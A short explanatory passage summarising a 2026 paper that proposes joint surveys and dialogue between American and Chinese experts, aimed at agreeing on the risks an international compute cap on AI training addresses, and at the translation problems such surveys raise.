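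In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposed surveying American and Chinese experts together. The proposal came out of research on how an agreement to limit AI might end. The paper considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which governments could raise once they were satisfied that the risks had fallen. To agree that the risks had fallen, they would need to know which risks the cap was meant to address. If American officials were worried about AI escaping human control and Chinese officials about unemployment, a breakthrough in alignment would satisfy only the American officials.

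The paper suggests that a joint survey could reveal unexpected common ground within and between the countries. It also recommends dialogue between the experts, because this would probably produce agreement faster than surveys alone.

Such a survey would need careful wording in both languages. An American expert might take "third-party audit" to mean an audit by a private firm, while a Chinese expert might take it to mean one by a state agency. Even if 90 percent of each group supported audits, the researchers would still need to ask who should carry them out and whether a foreign inspector could see the results.
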